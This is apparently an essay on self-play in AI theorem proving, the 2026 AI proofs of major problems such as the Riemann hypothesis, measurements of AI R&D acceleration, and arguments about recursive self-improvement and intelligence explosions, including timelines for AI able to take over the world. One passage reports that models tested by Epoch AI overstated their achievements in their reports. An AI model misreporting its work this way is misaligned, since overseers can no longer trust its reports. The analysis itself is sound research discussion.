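Chae and colleagues ran the same test on 3- and 7-billion-parameter models trained with Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the starting models when given few attempts and worse when given many. The shortfall was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve a model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but there was no sign that it extended the range. Entropy also fell during these runs. A reward that favoured problems with a 50% solve rate left the final accuracy 2% lower.

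They also adapt a theoretical argument from Wu and colleagues. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every possible answer by some weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that starts with probability zero will stay at zero, so if the starting model could never produce a proof, the trained model can't either.

The argument is valid but excludes very little, because language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network gave every legal move some chance, so by this standard it learned no new abilities in reaching superhuman Go. Chae and colleagues also give a version for very unlikely answers, which limits how much their total probability can grow in one step. But if that limit were a factor of 1.1, 200 steps would still allow growth by a factor of about 190 million. The argument also treats each problem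 separately, whereas training a network on one problem changes its answers to others.

The practical obstacle is finding the first correct proof. If a prover has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a certain proof on each attempt, it won't succeed in eight million attempts, and training will have nothing to reinforce. Training on easier conjectures could raise the chance to one in a thousand before the prover tries the original problem again.

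Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that this sometimes happens. Self-play solved more problems than repeated sampling from the starting model, and it solved about 130 problems that reinforcement learning never solved. The second comparison is not quite fair because self-play made twice as many attempts, but reinforcement learning had nearly stopped improving by the end of its run. Chae and colleagues mention another favourable case: Liang and colleagues (2025) used self-play to rewrite existing problems and reported gains even with many attempts.

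Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Under a strict definition, an ability is new only if the starting model could not have shown it in any number of attempts. Self-play has not been shown to add such an ability, and hardly any training could. Under a looser definition, an ability is new when it first comes within a practical number of attempts, and self-play has added some abilities of this kind. The looser definition matters more for how far a prover can improve, because no one can run a trillion attempts at every problem. The evidence under that definition is still thin, with a few hundred rounds in Lean on one side and two small models trained on programming tasks on the other.

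### Which failures look repairable

Three of these failures have a remedy that has worked at least once. A strict gate stopped the collapse in Python, a different training rule kept the prover's attempts varied, and training the conjecturer kept it producing usable problems for longer. The failures are also easy to detect, because falling entropy, a shrinking supply of usable problems and a reward that drifts away from accuracy all appear in the metrics researchers record during training. I expect engineers to get steadily better at preventing them.

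The Guide only partly repairs the collapse into "or" statements. It catches the faults that Bailey and colleagues had noticed and written into its instructions, much as Lenat threw out Eurisko's bad heuristics by hand. A longer run could produce a kind of useless problem that the instructions don't cover. Bailey and colleagues doubt that a fixed Guide would be enough for the hardest problems, because the most helpful kind of stepping stone will change as the prover improves. AM's fixed heuristics lost their usefulness in much the same way.

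No change to the training rule gives the system a measure of what is worth proving. In Go, the score provides that measure. In Self-Guided Self-Play, it comes from the list of 3,323 problems, which is based on mathematics written by people. When Bailey and colleagues stopped showing the unsolved problems to the conjecturer and rewarded it for difficulty alone, the benefit of self-play disappeared. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have a reliable verifier, varied problems and stable training, and still be working on a question that is no longer worthwhile. Unlike the other failures, this one does not show up in the system's own measurements.

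Bailey and colleagues suggest training the Guide by rewarding it for favouring conjectures that soon led to a solution of the target problem. This would replace their hand-written marking scheme with something the system could measure itself, and the Guide could keep adapting as the prover improved. The system would still need target problems, and once the prover had solved all the ones it could, someone would have to choose more. Otherwise, the system would need a formal measure of how interesting a problem is that was good enough to use for choosing them. The measures proposed so far are poor at distinguishing a good theorem from a dull variant of it.

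## Observation: AI in research mathematics and in AI development, 2025 to 2026

The Lean experiments on self-play used fairly small models and mostly competition-style problems. In the second half of 2026, much larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic began to solve famous research problems, and some writers took this as a sign that AI would soon be able to improve itself. These models can do far more mathematics than STP or AlphaProof, but they are weaker evidence about self-play because the companies have disclosed little about how they trained them.

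### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers lie along the number line. A classical formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. The hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards, the formula's error is less than

√x × log x / (8π),

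which comes to about 550 when x is a million. Counting primes can confirm this for particular values of x but never for all of them.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's language model, Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), he had also tried a version the AI wrote in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he called it unreadable.

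Few people expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus still put the likely date in the 2040s in July, and at 2035 just before the announcement.

### How to check 17 million lines

Nobody had to read the proof to check it, but a single run of Lean was not enough either. Lean confirms that a proof is correct for the statement as written, so the checkers also had to make sure that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, goes through four requirements:

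1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and Lean had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own core program accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory itself is sound.

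The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so a malicious program hidden in the Lean files could not have affected the outcome.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, including one for added axioms, because a Lean file can declare its conclusion as an axiom and still compile. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker examined the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest and found no errors.

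### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge credits Claude with much of the hardest work. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, where the task is to count the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted with repeats, than its degree, so if a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

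This is hard to imitate with whole numbers because the usual way to detect a repeated zero is to differentiate the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 7. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he looked for a setting in number theory where a similar combination might succeed. He wrote that once he had found one, Claude "far outpaced" him.

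His main example involves theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift could correspond to one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes and their powers up to X would need a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. When Alpöge released the proof, he was still absorbing its mathematics.

The timeline Mowshowitz summarises runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published the initial result, to 16 November, when the proof was finished. OpenAI's model produced that result, the mathematician Alpöge saw what to do with it, and Anthropic's Claude carried out most of the plan. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge, or how long Alpöge would have needed without Claude.

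### The wider record

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of many open problems resolved. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

The table lists some of the main results of 2026, along with what people gave each system to work on.

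| Date | Result | System | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra | Anthropic's Fable | The conjecture |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving liquids and gases | OpenAI's internal model | The problem |
| September | Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | The theorem and its existing proof |
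| 6 October | Hundreds of results across mathematics | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 problems |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Alpöge | The problem, the first ideas and guidance |

Most of these involved Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the day after the announcement, says that OpenAI wrote out its whole solution in Lean. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, involved translating a known proof into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

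The October release gives the best idea of how often such a model succeeds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

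These results were also cheap. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. TechSpot reports that the Navier–Stokes solution a month earlier cost millions of dollars in computing. The problems differ too much in difficulty to tell how far the cost of a given proof had fallen.

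Counterexamples, which can be easy to check and may need little theory, made up 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

### How much of this came from self-play?

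OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, gives the average computing power, summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems, and statistics about the problems the model attempted, but it does not describe how OpenAI trained the model. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the internal Claude model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

The companies may have used methods described in published research. The usual method takes a language model trained on human text and applies reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1, alongside systems that also generate their own tasks, such as Absolute Zero. A company could have used either method or a mixture, and the finished proofs would not show which, so self-play may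 have contributed a great deal to the companies' models or nothing.

Human mathematics contributed a great deal. Roman Sauer is known for a trick that replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned to see his own work in them.

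The best-known result of the October release, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, follows the same pattern. The full Riemann hypothesis limits the error in the prime-counting formula to roughly √x. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly x^θ for some fixed θ below 1, which is weaker but enough for most applications. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof used unexpected connections between existing concepts and relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts.

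These proofs refute the sceptical claim that a model which learns from human mathematics can never do what human mathematicians have failed to do. AlphaGo Master had already refuted the equivalent claim about Go. But the proofs do not show that a system could get this far without the human mathematics. Proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from the existing literature took less new work than anyone had realised, but proving it from the axioms alone may still take an enormous amount. A program like Minimo would first have to invent complex numbers, the zeta function and a good deal of modern number theory, and nothing in its training would indicate that any of these were worth inventing.

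Schaul chose the Riemann hypothesis as the target for his imagined closed system, but the work that proved the hypothesis was open to outside input at every stage. OpenAI's result and Alpöge's guidance both arrived during the work. The proof does settle one question that Schaul left aside, by showing that a practical amount of computing is enough to reach the theorem from present-day mathematics.

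To isolate the effect of self-play, a company would have to train two large models in the same way, except that one also practised on problems it created itself. Dong and Ma ran a small comparison of this kind in Isabelle, and Bailey and colleagues ran one in Lean. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model that can do research mathematics.

People also chose nearly all the targets. A partial exception came in August 2026, when Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a different result about the zeta function in the attempt. Anthropic says that the model offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had apparently recognised that an unplanned result was worth reporting, which Minimo's conjecturer could not do. But a model that has read thousands of papers on the zeta function has had many chances to learn what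 specialists find interesting, so the case is little evidence of how a system without those papers would choose.

### Does mathematics have a win condition?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, the real goal is understanding, and solving problems is only a proxy for it.

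If they are right, the comparison between a proof and a win at Go is misleading. A Go program that wins more games is better at Go, but a prover that produces more accepted proofs may not be getting better at mathematics, only at something that used to go along with it. Schaul's first condition was that the built-in feedback must stay in line with what the observer cares about. Lean's verdict meets this condition if the observer wants to know which statements are true, but not if the observer wants to understand why.

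The Riemann proof shows how far apart the two can be. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two much shorter Lean versions, so there are now several accounts of the same argument:

| Version | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | Lean | 17 million lines |
| Sernau's readable edition | Lean | 300,000 lines |
| Sernau's compact edition | Lean | 76,000 lines |
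| Claude's first write-up | Ordinary language | Over 250,000 pages |
| Rubinstein's guide | Ordinary language | 265 pages |

Lean gives the same verdict on the first and third versions, though one is more than 200 times as long as the other. Rewarding brevity would not fix this, because the edition meant for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Rubinstein's guide, a working draft he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is the closest to something a number theorist could study, but it leaves 13 steps as unproved hypotheses and relies on the Lean version for them. Two days after the release, mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true without being able to fully explain why.

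The gap between the proofs and human understanding of them may close. Specialists had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof by the time Quanta Magazine wrote about it, two weeks after its release, and AI systems helped to find, shorten and explain the Riemann proof. Understanding also has practical uses. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but concedes that the reason doesn't apply to anyone who is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

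The second option matters more for training an AI system, because a prover that only has to find the next proof does not need to share its understanding with people. OpenAI's result of 6 October helped produce the Riemann proof within six weeks, and it would have been just as useful if no human had ever enjoyed it. The medallists' objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI has mastered mathematics than against the claim that it can keep proving theorems.

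Mathematics also differs from Go in a way that matters even to someone who cares only about proofs. djbinder points out that professional Go players can keep competing however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved. A prover that has proved one theorem therefore needs another, and something has to choose it without the kind of win condition that mathematics has for each statement.

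### AI research as a task with a score

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. His argument is about AI systems that do research, whether or not self-play produced them.

Liu and colleagues provide a useful way to state what such research would have to achieve. They write one round of improvement as

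X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where X is whatever changes in round k, Φ is the feedback and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep. In AlphaZero, X is the neural network, Φ is the results of games, and I never changes. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires I to improve too.

Some tasks in AI research have a definite test that is almost as good as Lean's check of a proof. One is speeding up a kernel, a short program that carries out a basic operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A new kernel is better if it gives the same answers in less time, and a computer can check both within minutes.

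In 2025, Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. People supply a program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini language models generate changes to the code, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the next round of changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrices into blocks in a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

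This loop is real but weak. A Gemini model reduced the training time of later Gemini models, including those that could power a later AlphaEvolve. But the two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Even if each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and noted that each turn of the loop takes months.

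AlphaEvolve does not train by self-play. It has no opponent, and in this case the language models did not learn from their successes. It is very productive, but people choose the problems it works on.

### A learning rule found by machine

Another Google DeepMind experiment changed the learning rule itself, the part that people wrote for AlphaGo Zero. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), let a machine find this part with two nested loops:

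- In the inner loop, a population of agents learns to play video games. A second neural network, the meta-network, reads each agent's recent outputs and rewards and sets targets for it, and the agent adjusts its own network towards those targets.
- In the outer loop, a training algorithm adjusts the meta-network so that agents that follow its targets go on to earn higher rewards.

The agents also produce lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance, and the meta-network determines what they should predict. A human-designed rule normally specifies this, for example by having the agent predict its future score. Once the outer loop has finished, the meta-network can train new agents on new games without further changes, as a human-designed rule could.

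The rule discovered from 57 Atari games outperformed the existing human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on those games. It also worked well on sets of games not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered from 103 games and other environments, generally did better on unfamiliar tasks.

Here the improver itself improved, so the experiment comes closer to recursive self-improvement than AlphaZero does. But the outer loop that improved it was designed by people and stayed fixed throughout. A fully recursive version would use the discovered rule to run the outer loop, find a better rule, and repeat. The experiment did not do this, so there is no evidence about whether a second round would have gained as much as the first.

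It was not self-play either, since the agents neither competed with one another nor invented their games. But it bears on self-play indirectly, because researchers could in principle use such a rule to train a Go program or a prover, and an improvement in the rule would then add to the improvement from practice. The results also suggest that the supply of tasks limits the quality of the rule, much as it limits the quality of a prover.

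### Has AI research sped up?

The broadest evidence concerns whole companies, where AI agents write code, run experiments and help researchers choose what to try next. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

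This is the best evidence so far for the claim that the rate of improvement can rise, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. AI training also works best on clearly specified tasks, so progress on vaguer tasks may have sped up less. METR's estimate compares one pace with another but does not show whether the faster models will double the pace again.

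Google DeepMind, by contrast, found in the same month that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company put this down to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

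AI could write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose 20% of a project's time goes to writing code and 80% to waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI cut the coding time to zero, the project would still take 80% as long as before, and the company would complete only 1.25 times as many projects a year. To double the pace, AI would also have to shorten the other 80%, for example by choosing experiments that were more likely to work.

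Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict the October finding. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or he may have been using the term for any help AI gives in building its successors, and the October figures also show such help. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was giving a general impression.

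The METR and Google DeepMind results can both be true, since they concern different companies and different measures. Neither is evidence about self-play, because an AI agent that debugs a training program speeds up research in the same way whether it learned to program from human code, from exercises it invented or from both.

### Can AI invent a training method?

Speeding up existing research is easier than coming up with the idea behind it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could come up with such ideas. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and that the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. If the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, a model whose method reached 43 would have achieved 15% of the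 gain.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, and they had an unfair advantage because their training data already included it. Every test of this kind will have the same problem once the method is published, so only a new discovery can test later models fairly.

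One test with one target cannot show what AI will be able to invent, and stronger models were available by the end of the year. Still, Fable 5 had barely made a start on a problem that some human researchers had recently solved, in sharp contrast with mathematics, where a newer Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis within weeks of this test.

The quality of the feedback may explain part of the difference. Checking whether a proof step is valid takes almost no computation, while testing a change to a training method requires an experiment, and a small gain can turn out to be luck. The reports also overstated what the models had achieved. Lean would have rejected an overstated proof immediately, but Epoch AI's staff had to find these exaggerations by comparing the reports with the results.

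## Arguments from self-play to unbounded capability growth

AI systems have improved very quickly, but none has improved without limit, so anyone who expects unlimited improvement has to argue for it. Some arguments start from self-play and rely on its speed, its loop of search and training, the unlimited scope of mathematics, the transfer of skill from mathematics to other subjects, and the learner's independence from human examples.

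### Speed

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected broad ability to come from knowledge that builds up slowly in each subject, and from specialised components that many companies make and sell. Yudkowsky expected the basic design of the system, its architecture, to matter more. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted DeepMind's 2017 program as evidence for his side. His argument comes to this:

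1. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and it played better than the versions that did.
2. It became superhuman in three days. Within about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach.
3. Neither could have happened if accumulated knowledge and a market of specialised suppliers were a barrier to rapid progress.
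4. So a general AI could also gain ability very fast, even before it begins to improve itself.

Yudkowsky had based his main argument for foom on self-improvement, but he concluded from AlphaGo Zero that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

The second premise combines two different speeds. Self-play produced the gains within the three-day training run, but DeepMind's researchers took two years to find better designs. The two years therefore show how fast a well-funded team can progress on a neglected problem.

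Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve quickly at one task. He doubted that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that far outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a trend to data, and Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He argued that most problems need complicated combinations of tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. He thought neither view would be easy to prove wrong.

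Large language models have since given each of them some support. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord called these models thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, which could play three board games but no game with chance or hidden cards. One fairly simple design now writes essays, programs and proofs, which counts against Hanson's claim that breadth needs many specialised parts. But the models got their breadth from training on an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

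The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which is true only of some subjects. Go is one of them, because a program can generate everything it needs to know by playing. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and suggested that sceptics might fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn. He asked them to write the claim down and watch for evidence against it. The evidence so far is that AI can absorb such facts very quickly once people have recorded them. AlphaGo Zero's success provides little evidence about how quickly AI can discover unrecorded ones.

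### Did AlphaGo break a trend?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the same history with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve more smoothly. They disagreed about how big a jump AlphaGo was and what it implied.

Christiano started from a pre-AlphaGo graph on which Go programs had gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980, which he took to be roughly 200 rating points a year. DeepMind's ratings put its best program about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old pace but took about five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the lead came from extra hardware, and Christiano thought that ratings based on self-play exaggerate large gaps, but his final estimate of the lead was still about ten years.

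Christiano accepted that computer Go had made a large jump. He attributed it to a lack of earlier investment, since few people had worked on the problem and DeepMind spent far more than any of them. In his view, jumps like this are common in neglected fields and become rare once a technology turns into an industry, as AI has. He also argued that an AI able to transform itself in two hours would come after one that needed two years, probably years after.

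Yudkowsky thought that AI might matter little to the economy until it crossed some threshold, and then matter enormously. He cited human evolution as a precedent, since our ancestors' brains changed gradually but their power over the world grew abruptly once they could do things like increase their own food supply. Christiano replied that he could see no such threshold in the history of other technologies, but he agreed that if AI research were like AlphaZero, AI would improve itself extremely fast.

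The argument depends on that condition. AI research in 2026 is one of the best-funded activities in the world, so computer Go in 2015 is a poor model for it. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled also looks more like Christiano's gradual acceleration than a sudden break. Mathematics is a better case for Yudkowsky, because AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months after many years of heavy investment in AI. But a prover that improves steadily can also produce a jump in the number of solved problems. If many famous problems are about equally hard, it will solve none of them for years and then many at once.

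### Amplify and distil

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats self-play as a recipe for self-improvement. He describes AlphaGo Zero's training as alternating between two steps, amplification and distillation. Amplification uses extra computing power for a tree search that improves on the network's first answer. Distillation trains the network to give the improved answer straight away.

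A language model could go through the same cycle. It would first work on a problem at length, trying and checking different approaches, and reach a better answer than it could give immediately. Training would then teach it to give that answer without the intermediate steps. When the new model worked at length, it would start from a higher level and might solve problems that the old one couldn't.

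According to this argument, a language model could improve far beyond its starting point, as AlphaGo Zero did, if longer thinking gives better answers, training can build most of the improvement into the model, and both remain true round after round. Ord thinks this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, and that a language model could improve its general intelligence this way instead of its skill at one game. He does not claim the improvement would be endless. It might level off quickly, take too long per round, or need a much larger network each time.

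AlphaGo Zero's improvement ended at a fixed point, a state that another round of training leaves unchanged. Self-play can reach a fixed point because search has nothing left to add, as with a network that already plays perfectly, or because the network can't absorb the improvement that search still provides. AlphaGo Zero stopped for the second reason. At the end of its 40-day run, search still added 2,130 rating points to the network's play, but further training barely improved the network's predictions of the moves search would choose.

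A simple model shows how self-play can reach a limit. Suppose that in each round search adds 10 points to a network's skill, and distillation then loses half the skill the network had at the start of the round, because a stronger player's judgement is harder to fit into the same network. A network that starts at 0 reaches 10 in the first round. In the second, search lifts it to 20 and distillation loses 5, leaving 15. The next two rounds take it to 17.5 and 18.75. Its skill approaches a fixed point of 20, where search would add 10 points and distillation would lose 10. If a larger network lost only a quarter of its skill in each round, the fixed point would be 40. Engineers can therefore raise the limit by using a larger network, but the loop does not raise it by itself.

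Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. In AlphaGo Zero it was only the network, because the search and the training rule were also part of the cycle but did not improve.

Language models face a further difficulty on tasks where nobody can check the answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from who won as well as from the search's choices, so the results of real games corrected its mistakes. A proof checker can do the same for mathematics. If the task is to write a good essay on foreign policy, longer thinking might make the essay more persuasive without making it more accurate, and distillation would then teach the model to persuade. Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping only the most original and insightful, but this requires a way to judge originality and insight. The assumption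 that longer thinking keeps improving the answers is therefore the weakest part of the argument for such tasks.

### When gains add up

In the simple model above, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the previous one, and their sum approaches 20 but never exceeds it. If each gain is a fraction q of the previous one, the sum approaches the first gain divided by 1 − q. That limit is 100 when q is 0.9 and 1,000 when q is 0.99, so a loop with a strict limit can appear to have none for dozens of rounds.

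Gains can also shrink while their total grows without limit. Suppose the gain in each round is 10 divided by the round number, giving 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on. The first two gains are the same as before, but the total passes 20 in the fourth round and eventually passes every number, although it takes 12,367 rounds to reach 100.

In all these examples the gains get smaller. Improvement speeds up only if a more capable system gains more per month, either because each round brings a larger gain or because the rounds get shorter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with the equation that most recent models use,

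dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase and k is a constant. The exponent r is the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of kAʳ⁻¹, which rises with A only if r is greater than 1.

For research done by AI, r has a useful breakdown. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run. Two effects hold back their progress. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In Ord's notation

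r = 1 + λ − β,

where λ measures how much extra research the extra researchers produce and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers raises their output by a factor of 1.5. If the next 1% improvement also takes 1.3 times as much research after efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by about 15%, since 1.5 / 1.3 is about 1.15. If that improvement takes twice as much research, the growth rate falls by 25%.

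AlphaGo Zero does not fit this model because getting better at Go did not add to the capacity to design learning algorithms. Its training can show that a feedback loop runs without human examples, but it provides no estimate of λ or β for AI research.

Ord's own contribution is to take account of how long each trip round the loop lasts, which he calls the generation time. The equation above treats improvement as continuous. If r is greater than 1, it sends A to infinity by a definite date, a result that mathematicians call a singularity. But an AI company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help with the next one, so real improvement comes in steps. Ord proves that capability passes every level by some finite date only if two conditions both hold:

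- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.
- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.

The table applies this to a system that starts at 10.

| Gain in each round | Length of each round | Course of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5 and so on | Always a month | Never reaches 30 |
| Always 10 | Always a month | No limit, at a steady pace |
| Equal to the current level | Always a month | No limit, doubling every month |
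| Always 10 | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on | Passes every level within 4 years |

The system in the last row gains far less per round than the one above it, but it is the only one that reaches infinity in a finite time. Its timing comes from a 1980s thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs doing research double the speed of the computers they run on, so the next round of work takes half as long.

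Rounds of AI research can't become arbitrarily short. Rewriting the instructions around a model may take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Once rounds reach their minimum length, a singularity is impossible, however large the gain from each round. AlphaGo Zero's rounds also took time, averaging about 50 minutes for each batch of 25,000 games in its 40-day run, and becoming a better player did not make the games any quicker to play.

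Ord therefore thinks that on the most likely explosive path, progress first speeds up as AI takes over research from people and the rounds get shorter, then continues at a much higher but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. The limit might come from the physics of computing, a lack of suitable training data, or flaws in the AI that began the process.

According to the paper, an elasticity above 1 over a few years does not prove that an explosion has begun, because that depends on the whole course of later improvement. The paper also notes that growth can be dangerous without exploding, since even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

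In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science was 2038, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He said much depends on whether further progress needs only many small adjustments to current methods, which AI may be able to make, or rare new ideas, which it had not yet shown it could produce. He was speaking before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's estimate. Slower self-improvement would not rule out superhuman AI, since *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists self-improvement as one of four routes to it, alongside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination between AI agents.

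### A subject with no last theorem

Unlike Go, which has a best possible level of play on any given board, mathematics always has another theorem to prove. Some people conclude that a program which sets and proves its own theorems can go on improving forever. They also assume that a system which always has something left to prove will keep getting better at proving things.

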